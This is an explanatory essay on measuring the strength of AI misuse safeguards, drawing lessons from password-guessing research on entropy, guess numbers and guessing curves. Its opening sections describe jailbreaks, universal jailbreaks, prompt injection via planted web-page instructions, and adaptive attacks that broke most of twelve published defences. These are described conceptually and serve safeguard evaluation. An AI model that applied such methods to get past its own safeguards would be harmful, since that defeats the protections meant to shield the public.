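# Measuring the Strength of AI Misuse Safeguards with Adaptive Attackers: Lessons from Password Research

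## What does it mean to measure the strength of an AI safeguard?

A misuse safeguard is a technical measure that stops users from getting harmful information or actions out of an AI system. Developers need safeguards because the abilities that make a large language model useful, such as explaining chemistry or finding flaws in software, would also help someone build a weapon or break into a network. Measuring a safeguard's strength means finding out how well it holds up against people who want to get past it. This is hard because those people can watch what the safeguard does and then try something else.

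Computer security had the same problem with passwords. Researchers used to rate a password by its entropy, a score based on its length and character types, until simulated attacks showed that this score poorly predicted how many guesses the password would survive. They now measure strength by the number of guesses itself. The testing of AI safeguards is also changing, from scores on fixed sets of attacks to tests with attackers who adapt, with some account of the effort and resources they need to succeed.

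### The layers of a safeguard

The definition above follows *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* by the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests AI models. The term "safeguard" covers several different mechanisms, and a commercial system usually combines them. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) sorts them by stage: training, classifiers around the deployed model, and monitoring after release.

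*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) lists the safeguards that a hypothetical developer might use if it had to argue that its AI assistant's risk stays below a set limit. Refusal training teaches the model to decline requests that might help someone cause large-scale harm. Two filters, which are programs separate from the model, classify text as acceptable or harmful. The input filter checks each request before it reaches the model, and the output filter checks the request and answer together before the answer reaches the user. Both filters block text they classify as harmful and log the incident. The developer uses the log to monitor accounts. A user who keeps sending suspicious requests gets a temporary suspension, then a warning, then a ban. In serious enough cases, a person reviews the record and reports the user to the authorities. An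 identity check makes it harder for a banned user to return under a new account.

These layers hinder an attacker in different ways. A refusal wastes one attempt, while a ban removes an account and may force the attacker to get another identity, so it is awkward to combine them in a single score. Repeated bans also leave testers less time to look for holes and make the results less consistent, so Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring bans separately. In the main test, accounts stay open, the developer tells testers when they would have been banned, and each would-be ban adds time to their recorded total.

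Test results also depend on which layers were in place. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They expect systems with added guardrails to hold up better than bare models. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a project of the research organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested models that companies host on their own servers, where they can add filters. Both teams measure robustness, but the first measures it for a model alone and the second for a model together with any filters the company has added.

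### Jailbreaks, red teams and judges

A jailbreak is an input or conversation that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. The user is working against the intentions of the model's designer, as Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Researchers often study jailbreaks together with prompt injections, in which an outsider works against the user, for instance by planting instructions in a web page that the user's AI agent will read.

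Most jailbreaks are narrow: they work for one request and fail for the next. A universal jailbreak works across many harmful requests with little or no change, and it worries developers more, because a serious misuse attempt is likely to involve a long string of questions and a universal jailbreak spreads the cost of one discovery over all of them. How many requests count as "many" depends on the author. Clymer and colleagues set the bar very high. Their universal jailbreak is a simple recipe that turns any question into an input to which the model responds just as it would with no safeguards at all. Timm and colleagues settle for a technique that succeeds on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattack. A system could be free of universal jailbreaks by one definition and have dozens by the other. (The AI Security Institute reports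 finding them in every system it tested, though for some models the search now takes its experts longer.)

A red team is a group of people who look for jailbreaks on a developer's behalf. They may be employees, contractors or outside users, and they earn pay or other rewards for safely showing that they can get past the safeguards. Programs can also do part of the work.

A judge then decides whether the attack worked for each response. The judge can be a person or a program, and is now often another language model. The most common figure in the field is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a response that the judge counts as harmful. If a red team tries an attack on 200 harmful requests and the judge counts 40 of the responses as harmful, the ASR is 40 divided by 200, or 20%.

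The hard part of calculating an attack success rate (ASR) is deciding which responses count as successes. Maple and colleagues could not always reproduce the success rates reported in the papers their attacks came from, and one reason they give is that the field has no standard definition of a successful jailbreak. Some studies count any response without an explicit refusal. Others count only substantive attempts at an answer, or only responses that fulfil the harmful purpose of the request. Suppose that 90 of the 200 responses contain no refusal, 60 make a real attempt, and 40 deliver what the request asked for. The ASR for the same attack on the same model is then 45%, 30% or 20%, depending on the definition.

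Judges also make mistakes. Timm and colleagues' automated judge matched human labels on 89% of 600 responses. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attacks and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. At those error rates, the judge in the example would catch about 31 of the 40 true successes and add about 4 false ones from the other 160 responses, so the published figure would be about 17% instead of 20%. That error would be tolerable if it stayed the same from test to test, but the judge missed 33% of the true jailbreaks in biology and 11.4% in cybersecurity. Maple and colleagues found that language-model judges tend to err in the other direction, marking safe responses as unsafe, so a reader who knows only the ASR cannot tell whether it is too high or too low.

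### Scoring a defence and attacking it

Even with a perfect judge, a tester must still choose which attacks to try, and that choice is central to measuring a safeguard's strength. A static metric is a score computed without an attacker who reacts to the defence. Examples include a password's entropy and the refusal rate on a fixed set of prompts.

The benchmark from MLCommons, a consortium that publishes standard tests for AI, is a careful and recent static test. Maple and colleagues chose 264 harmful prompts, 24 for each of eleven kinds of harm. They sent each prompt to each model twice, once in plain form and once rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. The attacker sends one message, sees one response and stops. Across all models, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% for the plain prompts to 18.65% under attack, a difference of 7.57 percentage points that Maple and colleagues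 call the resilience gap.

Such a test is useful because every model faces the same conditions, and next year's models can be tested the same way. Maple and colleagues acknowledge that it covers known techniques, not new ones. But its score can differ greatly from what people usually mean by strength. Three of the five larger models gave *fewer* unsafe responses under attack than to the plain prompts, so their resilience gap was negative. Maple and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including models failing to understand the rewritten prompts and models refusing because the prompt looked like a jailbreak, whatever it contained. A real attacker who noticed this would send the plain request instead, but a fixed procedure can't switch to whichever prompt works better.

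An adaptive attacker knows or learns how the defence works and changes the attack to suit it. Timm and colleagues call an attack dynamic if the attacker queries the target repeatedly and adjusts the attack to the responses. They count an attack as static if a language model rewrites a request once without seeing how the target responds, however clever the rewriting. Nasr and colleagues also require an adaptive attacker to design the attack around the particular defence and spend considerable resources on it. They base this on the long-standing rule in computer security that one should assume the enemy knows how the system works. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* also lists red-teaming and static evaluation on existing datasets as separate kinds of evidence. Adaptation can make a very large difference to the results. Nasr and colleagues got past twelve published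 defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the majority had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

An adaptive test can show whether a defence can be broken at all or how much effort breaking it takes, and researchers disagree about which matters. Nasr and colleagues want to know the first, so they deliberately give their attackers plenty of computing power. They think a defence that can be broken in 24 hours with a cluster of ordinary graphics chips isn't secure in the way good encryption is. Clymer and colleagues measure the effort. They record how many harmful requests each red-team member gets past the safeguards in a given amount of time, then ask whether needing that much time would deter a novice with less than $30,000 to spend. The novice gains nothing by trying if getting past the safeguards takes longer than the model's help would save.

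The stricter test seems right for someone who announces a new defence and calls it robust. But a company deciding whether to release a model probably has to accept safeguards that someone can break, so it mostly needs to know how much breaking them would cost. Measuring that cost is separate from testing against adaptive attacks. Timm and colleagues put a dollar price on finding a universal jailbreak, but they used only static attacks, so their price applies only to those. They say that dynamic methods, which they left for later work, can do better against the most robust targets.

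### The older case of password guessing

Password researchers have measured this kind of attacker effort for years, though they count it in guesses. Guesses are the natural unit because of how websites store passwords. A well-run site stores a hash of each password, which is a string of fixed length produced by a hash function that is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. When a user logs in, the site hashes what the user typed and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who copies the file gets only the hashes.

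The thief can still guess, by hashing likely passwords and looking for a match. Sites therefore add a salt, a random value hashed with the password, so that two users with the same password have different hashes and the thief cannot use tables of hashes computed in advance. They also choose a deliberately slow hash function. *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), requires salting and hashing and states that their purpose is to make each guess take more work for an attacker who has the file.

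In offline guessing, the attacker works from a stolen password file on private machines and is limited only by their computing power. NIST's *Strength of Passwords* puts the current rate at many billions of hashes per second. In online guessing, the attacker has to use the site's login page, where the site counts failures. NIST allows at most 100 consecutive failed attempts on an account before the site must disable the password, though an attacker may get more in total because the count can restart when the real owner logs in. Some sites are much stricter, and Ur, Kelley and Komanduri (2012) point out that all but the most obvious passwords resist an attacker who has only three or five tries.

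In *Pushing on String*, Florêncio, Herley and van Oorschot roughly estimate that an online attacker will make no more than a million guesses against an account, while a credible offline attacker will make at least a hundred trillion, or 10<sup>14</sup>. A password that a guessing program reaches on its billionth try is therefore far stronger than it needs to be against someone guessing at the login page, but useless against someone who has stolen the password file. Making it a thousand times harder to guess would change neither outcome. Whether a password's fixed place in the guessing order is good enough depends on the attacker.

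Attacks on AI systems roughly parallel online and offline password guessing. A company that hosts its model can watch the attempts and close accounts, as a site can at its login page, while someone who has downloaded an open-weight model works unobserved, like a thief with a stolen password file. None of the works on safeguards named above develops this parallel, so it rests on comparing two separate groups of findings, which do not match everywhere. A password guess can be checked against the hash, without a fallible judge. Nasr and colleagues also describe password cracking as an exception among attacks because the search is simple enough to automate, while most new attacks on computer systems still depend on human ingenuity.

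Still, a site's owner can compare "survives a billion guesses" with the number of guesses an attacker could make. An attack success rate of 20% doesn't allow such a comparison because it omits what the attacker knew, what resources the attacker used, and what the judge counted as a success. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* asks which safeguard metrics developers should use and what thresholds they could set for a given level of risk. Setting a threshold first requires deciding what a tester must report with a strength figure so that others can rely on it.

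## Why did entropy misjudge how hard passwords are to guess?

NIST once set thresholds of this kind for passwords. The 2006 edition of its *Electronic Authentication Guideline* let operators of login pages convert their password rules into a score, an estimate of entropy in bits, and use it to calculate how many wrong guesses they could safely allow. In *Testing Metrics for Password Creation Policies* (2010), Weir, Aggarwal and colleagues doubted that any other document had influenced password rules as much. They also ran the attacks that discredited the score.

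### What entropy measures

Claude Shannon introduced entropy in 1948, in work on how far a message can be compressed. For passwords, the formula is

*H* = −Σ *p<sub>i</sub>* log<sub>2</sub> *p<sub>i</sub>*

where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability that a user picks the *i*-th possible password, and the sum runs over all of them. The quantity −log<sub>2</sub> *p* is small for a common password and large for a rare one, and entropy is its average over everyone who chooses a password. A fair coin flip has 1 bit of entropy. A coin that lands heads 70% of the time has about 0.88 bits, because its result is easier to predict.

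As Bonneau explains in *The science of guessing* (2012), entropy is roughly the average number of questions of the form "is the password in this set?" needed to identify a password. One such question could rule out half the candidates, but someone guessing at a login page can only test one password at a time.

For passwords that a machine picks at random, the difference doesn't matter. The 94 characters on a standard keyboard can form about 6 × 10<sup>15</sup> eight-character strings, or roughly 2<sup>52</sup>, so a random one has about 52 bits of entropy. All the strings are equally likely, so no order of guessing is better, and the chance of success is the number of guesses divided by 2<sup>52</sup>. People don't choose passwords at random, and in 2006 nobody had good data on how they do choose them.

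### The NIST rule

NIST wanted such data, but system administrators were reluctant to hand over their users' passwords. It turned to Shannon's experiments on English instead. Shannon had shown people a piece of text and asked them to guess the next letter, and from their guesses he estimated that the first letter carries 4.6 to 4.7 bits and that letters after the eighth carry about 1.5. Assuming that passwords resemble English text, which it admitted was a big assumption, NIST arrived at this rule:

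- The first character counts for 4 bits.
- Each of the next seven characters counts for 2 bits.
- Each character from the 9th to the 20th counts for 1.5 bits.
- Each character after that counts for 1 bit.
- A policy that requires both upper-case letters and non-alphabetic characters earns a bonus of 6 bits.
- A policy that checks new passwords against a dictionary of at least 50,000 common choices earns up to 6 bits. This bonus shrinks to zero at 20 characters, because a password that long has to be a phrase of dictionary words if anyone is to remember it.

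A policy that requires only seven characters therefore scores 4 + (6 × 2) = 16 bits. The guideline then treated a 16-bit password as a random pick from 2<sup>16</sup>, or 65,536, equally likely ones. Its lowest level of assurance, Level 1, tolerated a 1 in 1,024 chance that an attacker would guess a given user's password during the password's lifetime. Dividing 65,536 by 1,024 gives 64, so the site could allow 64 guesses. Level 2 tolerated a 1 in 16,384 chance, so the site could allow only four.

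The number of guesses allowed grew quickly with the entropy score. In one of NIST's examples, a site requires eight characters of mixed types and checks passwords against a dictionary, which earns 30 bits and permits about 65,000 guesses at Level 2. If the site locks an account for a day after six failures and makes users change their passwords every two years, an attacker gets at most 4,380 attempts, so the site counts as very safe under the rule.

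### Attacking 32 million real passwords

By 2010, researchers had the data that NIST had lacked, because an attacker had stolen more than 32 million passwords from RockYou, a company that made applications for social networks, and posted them online. Weir and colleagues shuffled the list and divided it into sets of a million. They used five sets to build a guessing list, with the most common password ("123456") at the top, and attacked a different set. They tried each guess against every account in that set, like an attacker at a login page who doesn't care which accounts he gets into. To simulate a minimum-length rule, they kept only the passwords that met it.

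They then gave the attacker as many guesses as the rule allowed. If the rule had been right, the attacker would have cracked 0.097% of the passwords at Level 1 and 0.0061% at Level 2.

| Minimum length | Score | Level 1 guesses | Cracked | Level 2 guesses | Cracked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 characters | 16 bits | 64 | 3.21% | 4 | 0.98% |
| 8 characters | 18 bits | 256 | 6.04% | 16 | 2.19% |
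| 9 characters | 19.5 bits | 724 | 7.19% | 45 | 2.92% |
| 10 characters | 21 bits | 2,048 | 7.12% | 128 | 2.63% |

The 64 guesses allowed under a seven-character minimum cracked about 33 times as many passwords as the guideline tolerated, and the 2,048 allowed under a ten-character minimum cracked about 73 times as many. The guideline allows 32 times as many guesses for the longer minimum because it counts the three extra characters as 5 bits of entropy, but the longer passwords were not 32 times harder to guess. A site that raised its minimum length and then followed the guideline would have become easier to break into.

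Weir and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in the experiment. First, RockYou did not enforce a single policy, so most people in the ten-character group may have chosen long passwords voluntarily. That group also used symbols more often than other users, and people required to use ten characters might choose worse passwords. Second, the accounts had little value, and users may take more care with a bank password. To check whether learning from the same site's passwords had given the attacker an unfair advantage, they also tried the guessing list on passwords leaked from other sites. It worked better on most of those sets than on RockYou's passwords.

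The largest improvement came from a blocklist, a list of passwords that a site refuses to accept. Weir and colleagues banned the 50,000 most common passwords in their training data and told the attacker which ones they were, so that it wasted no guesses on them. A seven-character minimum with this blocklist scores 22 bits, which allows 4,096 guesses at Level 1. Those guesses cracked 0.848% of the passwords, still almost nine times the tolerated share. Without the blocklist, however, an attacker had needed only four guesses to crack 0.98%. The blocklist therefore increased the number of guesses needed to crack the first 1% of accounts more than a thousandfold. That increase is worth at least 10 bits, but the rule gave the blocklist only 6.

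These figures also depend on how well the attacker had prepared. In another test, Weir and colleagues ran John the Ripper, a popular cracking program, with a dictionary of 869,228 words and settings meant for a long offline attack. After 50,000 guesses, roughly what an attacker could make in six days at one guess per account every ten seconds, it had cracked nearly 1% of the passwords. When they replaced its dictionary with the list sorted by popularity, the same number of guesses cracked over 25% of the passwords with at least seven characters and over 14% of those with at least ten.

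Both runs attacked the same passwords. The first run's dictionary held far more words than the attacker had guesses, and it was not designed for a short attack. A tester who had stopped after that run would have reported the passwords as about 25 times safer than they were. In the first run, length also seemed to make almost no difference below ten characters, but the second run showed that it did help.

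### Wrong in both directions

The rule was too optimistic about attacks with few guesses and too pessimistic about attacks with many. For a seven-character minimum, it implies that the share of cracked passwords equals the number of guesses divided by 65,536. It therefore predicts 0.1% after 64 guesses, 76% after 50,000 and all of them after 65,536. The real attack cracked 3.21% after 64 guesses and a little over 25% after 50,000.

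An attacker who cracks 3.21% of accounts with 64 guesses does as well as if each password had been picked at random from about 2,000, which is 11 bits of entropy. Cracking 25% with 50,000 guesses is equivalent to a random pick from about 200,000, or nearly 18 bits. The rule's estimate of 16 bits was therefore too high for the short attack and too low for the long one. Changing the number of bits assigned to each character would only make the rule's line steeper or flatter, and Weir and colleagues concluded that no such adjustment could make it match a real attack.

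The real curve bends because people's choices are uneven. Many users choose the same few passwords, which an attacker tries first, while others choose something that hardly anyone else would think of. Rules about character types don't make these choices as varied as one might hope. Among the seven-letter strings that Weir and colleagues took from passwords containing a capital, about 89% were either all capitals or had only the first letter capitalised, so an attacker could cover most of them with two versions of each guess. Among passwords that mixed digits with other characters, about 77% had the digits at the end. Symbols helped more, and slowed the attack even in its first thousand guesses.

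NIST called its bonus for such rules modest because it expected users to meet them in the most predictable way. But a fixed bonus raises the score of every password that meets the policy by the same amount, including easily guessed ones like "Password!1". According to Weir and colleagues, administrators felt safe with passwords that an attacker would guess almost at once, and they burdened users with rules that rejected passwords strong enough to survive any online attack.

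### Equal entropy, unequal strength

Entropy itself may still be the right measure, and the rule may just have estimated it badly. A reader of Weir's blog argued that entropy would be a good measure if anyone could compute it, but that doing so would take more passwords than exist in the world. Entropy is indeed hard to estimate. In Bonneau's data from nearly 70 million Yahoo users, 42.5% of users had a password that nobody else in the sample had, so a larger sample would keep adding new passwords and raising the estimate.

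Weir replied in Security Boulevard's *CCS Paper Part #2* (2010) that even a perfect estimate of entropy wouldn't help. He made up a variable with 100 possible values and chose their probabilities, so he knew its entropy exactly. A guesser's success rate was still nothing like what one would expect from the entropy. He then constructed three distributions with almost the same entropy but very different resistance to guessing, and pointed out that a distribution with higher entropy can even be easier to guess in a short attack.

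Two invented websites show how this happens. On the first, users pick at random among 1,024 passwords. Each has probability 1/1,024, or 2<sup>−10</sup>, so the entropy is 10 bits. On the second, half the users pick the same password and the rest pick at random among 262,144 others. The popular password contributes ½ × 1 = 0.5 bits to the sum. Each of the others has probability 2<sup>−19</sup>, so together they contribute ½ × 19 = 9.5 bits, which brings the entropy to 10 bits again.

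| | 1,024 equally likely passwords | One favourite and 262,144 others |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 10 bits | 10 bits |
| Accounts cracked by the first guess | 0.1% | 50% |
| Guesses per account to crack half the accounts | 512 | 1 |
| Guesses per account to crack three quarters | 768 | 131,073 |
| Average guesses if the attacker never gives up | 512.5 | about 65,537 |

An attacker who wants to break into a few accounts quickly would much rather attack the second site, while one who wants nearly all of the accounts would rather attack the first. So no single number could rank the two sites correctly for both attackers.

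The gap can also be arbitrarily large. Suppose the second site has 2<sup>*k*</sup> rare passwords instead of 262,144, which is 2<sup>18</sup>. Its entropy is then 1 + *k*/2 bits. With *k* = 198, that is 100 bits, which would normally suggest an unbreakable password, but the first guess still opens half the accounts. Even if 99% of users share the favourite, enough rare passwords among the remaining 1% will make the entropy as high as one likes.

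Theorems by John Pliam, Serdar Boztaş and Bonneau generalize this. Bonneau states them using the number of guesses per account that an attacker needs to crack a chosen share of accounts. He converts that number into bits by finding the random choice among equally likely options that would be as hard to crack to the same extent. For any share below 100% and any number of bits *m*, some distribution of passwords has an entropy at least *m* bits above this figure. On the second website, the figure for half the accounts is 1 bit, while the entropy is 10. The theorems also show that the effort needed to crack a larger share can exceed the effort for a smaller one by any margin. Knowing how well a set of passwords resists a brief attack therefore tells one very little about a long attack, unless one also knows something about how people choose. Bonneau replaces entropy with a family of measures,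 each defined for the share of accounts an attacker wants to crack.

Years before the 2006 guideline, *The Disparity between Work and Entropy in Cryptology* (Pliam, 1998) described the idea that entropy indicates an attacker's work as a common misconception. The attacks by Weir and colleagues added evidence that people choose passwords unevenly enough for the misconception to matter.

*Exploring Marginal Guesswork with the Theorem of Berry-Esséen* (Glaser, 2025) restates Pliam's result that entropy alone gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on the number of guesses needed for a given chance of success. It then derives an approximation, exact only in the limit, that combines entropy with the variance of information, which measures how widely −log<sub>2</sub> *p* varies from one password to the next. On the first website, −log<sub>2</sub> *p* is always 10, so the variance is zero. On the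 second, it is 1 for half the users and 19 for the other half, so no user's password has the average value of 10.

### Was it good enough as a rule of thumb?

In the rule's defense, NIST never claimed it was precise. It warned readers not to take the rule as more than "a very rough rule of thumb", offered its table of scores mainly as a relative guide, and said it was far from clear that compression was the best measure of a password's strength. It also recognized the danger of popular passwords. It calculated that if one user in 1,000 chooses one of the two most common passwords, an attacker who tries both on 700 accounts has about an even chance of getting into at least one. For this reason, Level 2 had a separate requirement, based on the single most popular password, which a site could meet with a dictionary check. The Level 2 results in the first table come from passwords without such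 a check, so they show that the score fails on its own, not that a site meeting every Level 2 requirement would have done as badly. The blocklist test covers that case too. In that test, 256 guesses, the number the rule allowed at Level 2, cracked 0.058% of the passwords, over nine times the tolerated share.

James Massey proved that entropy sets a lower bound on the *average* number of guesses, and Bonneau notes that people sometimes cite this result to justify using entropy. But the average describes an attacker who never gives up on any account, and a few extremely strong passwords can dominate it. More than twenty RockYou users appear to have chosen random 128-bit strings. These alone push the average for all 32 million accounts above 2<sup>106</sup> guesses, more than any attacker could make, even though the single guess "123456" opens many of the accounts.

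The rule was harmless as a reminder that longer passwords tend to be better. But the guideline went on to turn a rough score into an exact number of permitted guesses and a 1 in 1,024 risk. A rule of thumb isn't accurate enough for that calculation, because an error of only 5 bits makes the risk estimate wrong by a factor of 32. The rule may not even have worked well as a relative guide, since *Guess again (and again and again)* (Kelley, Komanduri and colleagues, 2012) found only very limited relationships between entropy estimates and resistance to guessing.

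### What NIST recommends now

NIST kept the rule for some time after it was refuted. The August 2013 edition of its guideline contained the same bit values and table, along with the remark that NIST lacked data on the passwords people choose. According to an encyclopedia article, *Password strength*, NIST dropped the approach in its June 2017 revision.

In the current version of *Digital Identity Guidelines*, SP 800-63B-4, Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues (2025) do not score passwords in bits. They write that entropy is easy to calculate when the distribution is known but "challenging" to estimate for passwords that people choose, so they use a simpler approach based mainly on length. This is a milder objection than Weir's, which was that even the exact value would be of no use.

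NIST now requires at least 15 characters for a password that is a user's only means of logging in, or eight if the site also asks for something else, such as a code from a device. Sites should accept passwords of at least 64 characters, including spaces, so that people can use whole phrases. They must not require a mix of character types, a rule that used to add 6 bits to the entropy estimate. NIST explains that breached passwords showed less benefit from such rules than expected, while the burden on users was severe. Someone who would have chosen "password" tends to choose "Password1" when a site requires a capital and a digit, and "Password1!" when it also requires a symbol.

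Sites must now compare each new password with a blocklist of common, expected or compromised ones, a check that was once an optional bonus. If they reject a password, they must tell the user why. Temoshok and colleagues say the list should cover the passwords an attacker is likely to try before reaching the site's limit on failed attempts, and that making it much longer adds little security and annoys users. That limit no longer depends on a score either, and is capped at 100 attempts for every password.

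Length still doesn't measure how many guesses a password would survive. Weir and colleagues had warned that even a minimum of 14 or 21 characters can fail if users type a familiar seven-character password two or three times. The current blocklist check might not catch this, because it compares the list with the whole password, not with parts of it.

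## How do guess numbers and guessing curves measure strength?

A password's guess number is how many guesses a given method takes to reach it. If a cracking program starts with "123456", that password has guess number 1 against that program, and a password it reaches on its billionth try has guess number one billion. The number depends on the method as well as the password, so the same password can have very different guess numbers against two programs.

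Finding this number is difficult, because the passwords that matter most are those that take the longest to guess.

### Counting guesses without making them

The obvious way to find guess numbers is to run a cracking program and note when it finds each password. In 2012, Kelley and colleagues estimated that a modern computer could make about 10 billion guesses a day. At that rate, the 10<sup>14</sup> guesses that a credible offline attacker might make would take 27 years.

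They were able to avoid this because most guessing programs are deterministic. A program trained on the same data makes the same guesses in the same order every time, so a researcher who already knows a password can calculate its position in that order. Kelley and colleagues call a program that calculates this position a guess-number calculator, and each guessing method needs its own.

A guess number is easiest to calculate for a brute-force method, which tries every string of a given length, starting with the characters that are most likely based on its training data. If the alphabet has *N* characters, the password has *L*, and the password's first character is the *k*-th one the method tries in that position, the method makes (*k* − 1) × *N*<sup>*L*−1</sup> wrong guesses before it reaches the right first character. The second character adds wrong guesses in the same way, with *N*<sup>*L*−2</sup>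 in place of *N*<sup>*L*−1</sup>, and so on. For example, if a three-character password from a three-letter alphabet uses the method's second choice, then its third, then its first, the method makes (1 × 9) + (2 × 3) + (0 × 1) = 15 wrong guesses before the correct one, so the password's guess number is 16.

Weir and his co-workers developed the strongest attack that Kelley and colleagues tested. It learns from leaked passwords which patterns people use and how they fill them in. For example, it treats "abc123" as three letters followed by three digits. It calculates the password's probability by multiplying the share of passwords with that pattern, the share of three-letter strings that are "abc", and the share of three-digit strings that are "123". It then guesses passwords in order, starting with the most probable.

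For this method, Kelley and colleagues built a lookup table:

1. For each pattern, they put all guesses with the same probability into one group.
2. They worked out the size of each group by multiplication. If any of three equally common words can come before any of ten equally common pairs of digits, the group holds 30 guesses.
3. They sorted the groups by probability and, for each one, added up the sizes of all the groups ahead of it.

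To find a password's guess number, they found its group and added the password's position within that group to the total number of guesses in the groups ahead. If 5,000 guesses come before the group of 30 and the password is twelfth in it, the guess number is 5,012.

The table removes the need to make each guess, but building it still requires listing all the groups. That took days on a cluster of 64 machines, and the tables had hundreds of billions of entries and took up as much as 1.3 terabytes each. Kelley and colleagues therefore stopped at 50 trillion guesses. Beyond that point, they could tell whether the attack would ever find a password, but not how many guesses it would need.

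### Estimating the number from a sample

Three years later, Dell'Amico and Filippone (2015), in *Monte Carlo Strength Evaluation*, replaced the table with a statistical estimate. Their method works for any guessing model that can do two things: give the probability of a password, and generate random passwords according to those probabilities. An attacker using such a model guesses in order of probability, so the strength of a password *α* is the number of passwords that the model considers more probable. To estimate it, one generates a sample of *n* passwords from the model and calculates

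*S*(*α*) ≈ Σ 1 / (*n* · *p*(*β*))

where the sum runs over every sampled password *β* whose probability *p*(*β*) is higher than that of *α*.

Rarer passwords get more weight in the sum to make up for appearing less often in the sample. Suppose a model gives 1,000 passwords a probability of 1/2,000 each and spreads the other half of the probability over much rarer ones. In a sample of 10,000, about 5,000 draws will be common passwords, and each adds 2,000/10,000 = 0.2 to the sum. The total is about 1,000, which matches the number of common passwords an attacker would try before reaching the rare ones.

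This works in general because password *β* comes up in a single draw with probability *p*(*β*) and then contributes 1/*p*(*β*), so on average it contributes exactly 1. Adding up these averages for all the passwords more probable than *α* gives the number of such passwords. Taking the mean of *n* draws doesn't change the average, but the typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, so a sample 100 times as large has a tenth of the error. In Dell'Amico and Filippone's tests, a sample of 100 to 1,000 passwords was enough to get the order of magnitude right, and 100,000 brought the error down to about 1%. The sampling has to happen only once, and after that, looking up a password takes a fraction of a second, even if it would survive 2<sup>80</sup> (about 10<sup>24</sup>) guesses.

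The estimate is much less certain for very strong passwords, because the sample contains few passwords that are nearly as rare and each one adds a huge amount to the sum. Dell'Amico and Filippone find this acceptable in a tool that advises users, because such a password is strong enough whatever its exact guess number. In *Revisiting Monte Carlo Strength Evaluation*, Stanek (2024) reduced the error for common passwords by about 29% by drawing passwords until the sample held *n* different probabilities, but he did not solve the problem for rare ones.

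Like entropy, a model's probability for a password is a poor measure of an attacker's work until someone converts it into guesses. Some researchers skipped this step, which may seem simpler, and compared guessing methods by probability. But Dell'Amico and Filippone found that passwords with the same guess number can have probabilities that differ by orders of magnitude from one model to another. They point out that a password with probability 2<sup>−15</sup> could be the first guess of one model and the thousandth of another.

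### Which password policy is stronger?

A guessing curve uses the guess numbers for a set of passwords to plot the share of passwords guessed against the number of guesses made. Kelley and colleagues used such curves to compare password policies, and the results depended heavily on the number of guesses at which they made the comparison.

The researchers collected 12,000 passwords from people they recruited online between August 2010 and January 2011. Most participants had to imagine that someone had broken into their email account and that their provider now required a new password under new rules. Each person created a password under one of seven policies and had to recall it shortly afterward, then again a few days later. In the most powerful attack, the guesser trained on public word lists, leaked passwords, and 500 passwords from each group in the study. It then attacked passwords it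 had not trained on.

| Policy | NIST score | Cracked after a billion guesses | Cracked by the end of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 8 characters | 18 bits | 40.3% | 63.0% |
| At least 8 characters, checked against a list of five billion likely passwords | 24 bits | 2.9% | 31.0% |
| At least 8 characters, with capital and small letters, a digit and a symbol, and no dictionary word | 30 bits | 1.4% | 26.4% |
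| At least 16 characters | 30 bits | 9.5% | 14.6% |

After a billion guesses, the attacker had cracked nearly seven times as many of the 16-character passwords as of the complex eight-character ones. The two guessing curves cross somewhere between a billion and a trillion guesses, and by the end the attacker had cracked almost twice as many of the complex passwords as of the 16-character ones.

A plausible reason is that, as Weir and colleagues had warned, people can satisfy a length rule by typing a familiar short password twice, which an attacker may guess early. The other 16-character passwords are too long for the attacker to guess. The complex policy rules out many of the laziest choices, but it leaves more passwords that an attacker can guess by continuing long enough.

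The better policy therefore depends on how many guesses the attacker can make. At a million guesses, a generous limit for guessing at a login page, the complex policy and the huge blocklist did significantly better than every other policy, so either is a better choice for a site where that is the only concern. The 16-character policy is better against thieves who have the password file. *Can Long Passwords Be Secure and Usable?* (2014) similarly describes earlier findings that long passwords with fewer other requirements can be more secure "in some circumstances". NIST's entropy rule gave the complex and 16-character policies the same 30 bits.

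Kelley and colleagues nevertheless recommend the 16-character policy overall, partly because their earlier work had found it easier for users by many measures. They caution that few sites required 16 characters at the time, so nobody had built guessing programs with such passwords in mind, and a program designed for them might do better.

The passwords also didn't protect anything valuable. To see whether participants behaved realistically, Kelley and colleagues surveyed users of their own university's email system, which enforced the complex policy. Of these users, 59% said they had written their password down, compared with 52% of participants under the same policy and at most 37% under any other. This is some evidence that participants treated complex passwords realistically, but the survey didn't cover 16-character passwords.

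Curves for different attackers also cross. Dell'Amico and Filippone ran several guessing methods against the RockYou passwords and found no overall winner. The pattern-based method did best at first, but methods that build a password one character at a time, based on the preceding few characters, later overtook it. The pattern-based method never found about a third of the passwords. Anand, Lakshmanan and Yari (2026), in *PassGPT+*, found another crossing between Hashcat, a standard cracking program, and a small language model they had adapted to guess passwords. After 100,000 guesses, Hashcat was slightly ahead, with 0.092% of the test passwords against 0.085%. After a million, the language model led by 0.78% to 0.69%. A comparison at only one of these budgets would not have shown the crossing.

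### How well does entropy track the curves?

Kelley and colleagues also found that the NIST entropy scores put the policies in the right order for the longest attack. After 50 trillion guesses, the policies scored at 18 bits had done worst, those at 24 bits better and those at 30 bits best. But the scores did not show how large the differences were, and they gave the same 24 bits to four dictionary and blocklist policies whose real strength varied widely.

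The other measure was an entropy estimate that they computed from the collected passwords by adding up the contributions of the number, type and content of the characters. They used Kendall's tau to compare the ranking of the eight groups of participants (seven policies, one of them tested with two scenarios) by estimated entropy with the ranking by share of passwords cracked. Tau is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of groups and −1 if they disagree on every pair. At a trillion guesses, tau was 0.71, which without ties means that the rankings agreed on 24 of the 28 pairs. At a million and at a billion guesses, the correlation was not statistically significant.

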